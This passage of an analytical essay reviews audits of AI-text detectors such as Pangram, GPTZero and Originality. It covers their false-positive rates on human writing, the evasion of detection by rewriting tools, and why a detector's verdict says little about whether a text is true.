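Thorat could not pool all the texts he had. A very small neural classifier trained on DetectRL had an AUROC of 0.98 on that collection but 0.64 on another, a sign that it had learned quirks of the collection. He therefore trained five such classifiers on different collections, ran all five on each candidate text, and discarded the texts that too many of them confidently misclassified. He kept 83–88% of the texts. None of this helps against a privately tuned generator, because a detector's developer cannot collect samples from it.

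Each addition to the machine class can also put more human writers at risk. Suppose a company builds ten sub-detectors, one for each generator, and flags a text if any of them does. Each catches 90% of its own generator's texts and flags 1% of human texts. If their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of human texts. To bring the total back to 1%, each sub-detector must flag only about 0.1%. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, its detection rate then falls from 90% to about 70%.

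When generators leave similar traces, fewer sub-detectors are needed because one can cover several generators. That may be why Dubois and colleagues' neural detector performed so well on a mixture of settings from a single model. Detecting a generator tuned to remove the shared trace would require a separate sub-detector.

False positives were already a problem on unfamiliar human writing in 2025. The ELOQUENT comparison set had 22 human texts, and the detectors flagged 15% of them on average. Bevendorff and colleagues blame two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but those two make up only 9% of the set, so some detectors must have flagged others. The detectors did better on writing by people who had tried to hide their own style, mostly recognising it as human.

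The human writing in the training data is changing too. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing*, published in September 2026, describes Fırat Mıhcı's study of 18,989 research abstracts from 2019 to 2026. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai, so he has a commercial interest in the question. The table shows how often words associated with AI appeared before and after late 2022.

| Field | Before, per 10,000 words | After |
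|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| Neuroscience | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change in mathematics was too small to distinguish from chance. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 and 0.12% in the incomplete data for 2026.

Mıhcı argues that machine text, rewritten by a second model to remove the usual signs, enters journals under human names and is then used to train detectors as an example of human writing. His word counts do not test this directly, because a successful rewrite would remove the words he counted and researchers may have picked up those words from their reading. The counts show that a detector relying on such words would score a 2024 abstract differently from a 2019 one.

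If the contamination is real, even a small amount limits how much machine text a detector can catch at a strict threshold. Suppose 5% of the texts that a company has labelled as human are machine-written, and are as easy to detect as any other machine text. If the company sets its threshold to flag 1% of this collection, the detector can catch at most 20% of machine texts, even if it flags no human text, because 20% of that 5% is 1% of the collection.

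Older reference texts avoid this. Thorat used Stack Exchange posts from before November 2022, and most of the human texts in the ELOQUENT set date from before 2020. But a detector trained on old writing may misclassify people whose writing habits have since changed. For example, a neuroscientist who has picked up "intricate" and "underscore" from her colleagues' papers is more likely to be mistaken for a machine if the detector was trained on abstracts from 2019 rather than 2026.

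## Audits of commercial detectors and the worth of a verdict

Most commercial detectors are neural classifiers, so audits of them provide only indirect evidence about stylometry. They can show whether machine text still differs from human writing in ordinary use, but not whether hand-designed features would detect the difference. Pangram uses a slightly modified transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. According to its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the company trains it on human texts and on machine texts that closely match them in content. It then searches a large pool of human writing for texts the classifier wrongly flags and adds them to the training data. The research group Epoch AI describes Originality as another classifier trained on labelled examples. It describes GPTZero as relying on how surprising a text's words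 are and how much that surprise varies, which is closer to a likelihood-based detector.

### Ordinary machine text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial product made almost no errors on ordinary text. This result is the best evidence against general pessimism about detection. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality and an open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text. Their 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, came from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. For each human passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one of similar length on the same topic.

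The table gives the errors at a threshold of 0.5, then the misses after Jabarian and Imas adjusted each threshold to flag no more than about 0.5% of the human texts. The ranges cover the four models.

| Detector | Human texts flagged at 0.5 | Machine texts missed at 0.5 | Machine texts missed under the 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
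| Originality | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the cap on false positives and still caught nearly all the machine texts. Originality missed more of them and wrongly flagged 0.55% of human texts, slightly over the cap. GPTZero met the cap only by flagging nothing. It had wrongly flagged the same share of human texts, about 14 of the 1,992, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those 14 probably had the same top score as most of the machine texts, in which case any threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would flag nothing.

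The RoBERTa detector flagged nearly everyone's writing as AI-generated, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.40 on news. Several of the tuning experiments targeted detectors of this type, so their results are a poor guide to how current products perform before anyone tries to evade them.

Pangram's results are slightly flattering. Jabarian and Imas set the capped thresholds on the same human texts they used to measure errors. Those texts came from public collections, which a vendor could have trained on. Even zero errors in 1,992 texts is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. Some machine texts may also have been too easy to detect, since one example printed in the paper is a model's refusal to write a joke.

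The audit also provides some direct evidence about vocabulary richness. Jabarian and Imas matched the lengths of the human and machine texts, avoiding the differences that made El Attar and colleagues' result hard to interpret. The machine texts had the higher average type-token ratio in all 24 combinations of model and text type. Claude Opus 4's blog posts averaged 0.815 and the human ones 0.714, both at about 200 words. Gemini's novel excerpts averaged 0.525 and the human ones 0.513. Recent chat models at an ordinary temperature (0.7 here) therefore seem to use a more varied vocabulary than people, though the difference is sometimes too small to be useful.

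*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports a smaller check in which two leading products, Pangram and GPTZero, each classified 200 human and 200 machine texts without error. Other products can be far less accurate. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a trial on ten articles that the Guild, an American writers' organisation, had published between 2020 and 2022. Pangram and Grammarly identified all ten as human-written, while Sidekicker rated every one mostly AI-generated.

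### False positives on applicants and non-native writers

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on writing that a university would need to check, the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Three of the six admissions cycles had deadlines no later than one day after ChatGPT's release, so nearly every flag in those years must be false. In each of those years, GPTZero flagged 0.1–0.3% of the essays, counting only its high-confidence "AI" verdicts, and Pangram flagged at most 0.1%. They found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

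Removing leftover markup, page headers and the essay questions from the files changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 2.7% of the total. Of these, 865 went from AI to non-AI. A teacher may therefore get a different verdict if they paste in the assignment question along with the essay.

Open detectors did much worse on non-native writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) obtained 135,389 academic documents from an English editing company, each in both the non-native author's original version and a professional editor's revision. They ran 13 open detectors at their standard settings. On originals from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple log-rank detector. The last result suggests that the detector's threshold was badly misplaced.

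The effect of the editing is more informative because the author and content stayed the same. Editing lowered the false positive rate of MAGE's neural detector from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Park and colleagues did not test commercial products, so their results do not contradict the low rates on the admissions essays.

### When a model imitates a known author

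Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026 on machine text that was harder to detect. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each saw samples of an author's work and wrote a new passage in that author's style. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a short, plain request, so differences in topic cannot explain the gap between the two conditions.

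| Detector | Human passages flagged | Missed, plain request | Missed, imitation | Missed, imitation of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10.1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 10.8% | 24% |
| Originality | 3.8% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 29% |

The detectors missed only 1–5% of the imitations of fiction writers. All three products did worst on scientific writing, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had so few passages.

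Epoch AI's miss rates include texts that Pangram and GPTZero labeled "Mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Counting those texts as detected lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. But the detectors also label some human writing "Mixed". When Isley and colleagues counted "Mixed" verdicts as detections, Pangram's false positive rate on the older admissions essays rose from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

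The commercial detectors still caught more than 80% of the imitations, whereas the likelihood-based detectors in the feature-inversion study often ranked such text as more human than human writing. However, the three models that wrote the imitations had not been tuned to evade detection. Rivera Soto and colleagues did tune their imitation system for evasion, and it brought nine other detectors close to chance on single texts.

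### Polished abstracts and rewriting tools

Many people use AI to improve text they wrote themselves. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on such text. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract and also wrote a new one from the corresponding article. Karr and colleagues then ran everything through Undetectable AI, a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table shows the share of abstracts each detector flagged.

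| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Published 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–15, polished by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New, written by Gemini from 2013–15 articles | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All Gemini versions from 2013–15, after the rewriting tool | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is currently more likely to be punished than deliberate evasion. Their numbers support this if "honest editing" includes letting a model rewrite the prose. They asked Gemini to make each abstract sound better and more human, not just to correct the grammar, so a student who only has commas fixed probably faces a lower risk. A flag on a polished abstract is an error only if the institution allows AI rewriting.

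The two products often disagreed about the same text. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.50 for the older set of abstracts and 0.54 for the newer one. So a student whose school uses Pangram would be more likely to get into trouble over a polished text than one whose school uses GPTZero. Kappa fell to about 0.2 after the rewriting tool was used, but the drop matters less than it seems to, because both products cleared nearly all of the rewritten texts and so must have given the same verdict on more than 90% of them. They disagreed mainly about which few to flag.

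Flags on the recent published abstracts are hard to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the abstracts in theology, 24% in political science, 10% in computer science and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to expect higher rates outside the sciences. Yet neither product flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013–15, so the usual style of those fields cannot explain the gap. Either more of the recent authors used AI, or their own style has moved closer to AI's.

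### Why the audits disagree

Jabarian and Imas rewrote texts with StealthGPT, another rewriting tool, and Pangram missed at most 5% of them for every combination of model and text type. A newer version of Pangram missed more than 96% of the machine-made abstracts after Undetectable AI had rewritten them. The tools, text types and dates all differ, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. The makers of rewriting tools have a strong incentive to adapt to detectors. Undetectable AI promises a refund if a detector flags its output, according to Karr and colleagues.

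Rewriting by Undetectable AI changed at least one feature that separated human from machine text in Jabarian and Imas's data. Across all of Karr and colleagues' texts, including the human originals, it lowered the average type-token ratio from 0.700 to 0.605. The texts also grew from 180 to 229 words, but by the rough length correction used earlier, the added length would lower the ratio only to about 0.635. The share of words with ten or more letters fell from 18.4% to 13.8%. A feature-based detector that treats varied vocabulary as a sign of machine writing would probably have missed more of these texts too.

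Neither audit measured whether the rewritten text was still usable. One of StealthGPT's versions of a news story about a failed bill to train state legislators blames a "recent court loss." That loss appears in neither the human article nor the machine version, and a reader who knew the subject would notice the addition.

Audit results also depend on the detector's version. GPTZero ran its December 2025 version on Jabarian and Imas's texts and reported one false positive, down from about 14 with the earlier version, and a miss rate of 0.7%. The company has an interest in the result and already had the texts, but it is right that audits treat detectors as static models and sometimes fail to name the version. Jabarian and Imas expected their results to go out of date and called for routine audits, like the stress tests that regulators give banks.

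The choice of human writers can matter as much as the choice of machine texts. Originality flagged about 0.1% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages at a threshold of 0.5, but 10% of Epoch AI's human fiction passages. Jabarian and Imas took their fiction from novels published before 2000, in excerpts averaging 967 words, while Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words from published short stories. The two tests may also have used different versions of Originality and different thresholds. A school whose students write short stories would learn little about its own risk of false positives from the lower figure.

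### How many accusations are false

Someone deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know what share of flagged texts are human. That share depends on the detector's error rates and on how common machine texts are. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that flags 1% of human essays and catches 90% of machine ones. If 5% of the essays are machine-written, the detector flags 450 of the 500 machine essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 95 of its 545 flags, or 17%, are false. The table repeats this calculation for a university where half the essays are machine-written, and for a detection rate of 23%. Nicks and colleagues' tuning reduced Originality's detection rate to that level at the same false positive rate.

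| Machine-written essays | Detection rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 4,500 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 23% | 115 | 95 | 45% |
| 50% | 23% | 1,150 | 50 | 4.2% |

With the same detector, a flagged essay is about 16 times as likely to have been wrongly flagged when cheating is rare as when it is common. Evasion raises the share of wrong flags further, because fewer cheats are caught while innocent students are flagged as often as before.

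The admissions data allow a rough estimate of how many flags on real essays are false. GPTZero flagged 9.0% of the essays in 2023 and 29.4% in 2025. Before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of human essays. If that limit still held, at most 0.3/9.0 = 3.3% of the 2023 flags and 0.3/29.4 = 1.0% of the 2025 flags were false. These shares are much lower than in the 5% example, partly because the false positive rate is lower and partly because AI use was so common. The estimate fails if applicants' own writing has since come to resemble a model's.

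The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of essays a person submits. Among applicants from the years before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.5–1.4%, roughly five times its rate per essay. Each applicant wrote about five essays, so the errors seem to have been spread across applicants rather than concentrated on a few. If that holds elsewhere, a student whose 40 essays during a degree go through a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% chance of at least one false flag. Acting only when several texts by one writer look machine-made would lower the risk to students.

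### When the verdict is right

A correct verdict on whether a machine wrote a text doesn't show whether the text is true or whether its author meant any harm. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well the neural detector built for Grover, a news-writing model, could classify text by origin and by truth. Their broad use of "stylometry" includes this detector. For each task in the table, they trained the detector on examples of that task, and guessing would score about 50%.

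| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell a machine-written article from a human one | 94% |
| Tell whether a model added one sentence to a human article | 95% |
| Tell whether a machine-written statement added to a news story is true | 71% |
| Tell whether someone has reversed 2 statements in a human article | 53% |
| Tell whether someone has reversed 10 statements in a human article | 65% |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence in an article of about 500 words, but only after training on examples from the same source. Without that training, its accuracy was 37%. It was much worse at judging truth, and even the 71% was partly due to length, since false statements tended to be longer and a classifier given only the length was right 56% of the time. In the last two tasks, the researchers made the false articles by adding and removing words such as "not", so nearly every word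 was still the human journalist's and there was almost no machine style to detect.

People tend to write differently when they lie, so earlier researchers had some success in detecting human deception from style. Schuster and colleagues found that a language model writes in much the same style whether its statements are true or false. They warned that a detector would stop separating honest writers from dishonest ones once both used the same models.

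Their 2019 warning was mostly about the future, but such use is now common. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, even though the program had forbidden AI-written essays. Many workplaces have no such rule. A researcher who has a model polish a sound abstract can get the same verdict as one who has it invent the findings, while a person who invents findings without a model passes. Checking the claims works better. When two volunteers judged the statements added to news stories by Schuster and colleagues, the one who saw only the text scored an F1 of 0.68, and the one who could look things up scored 0.84.
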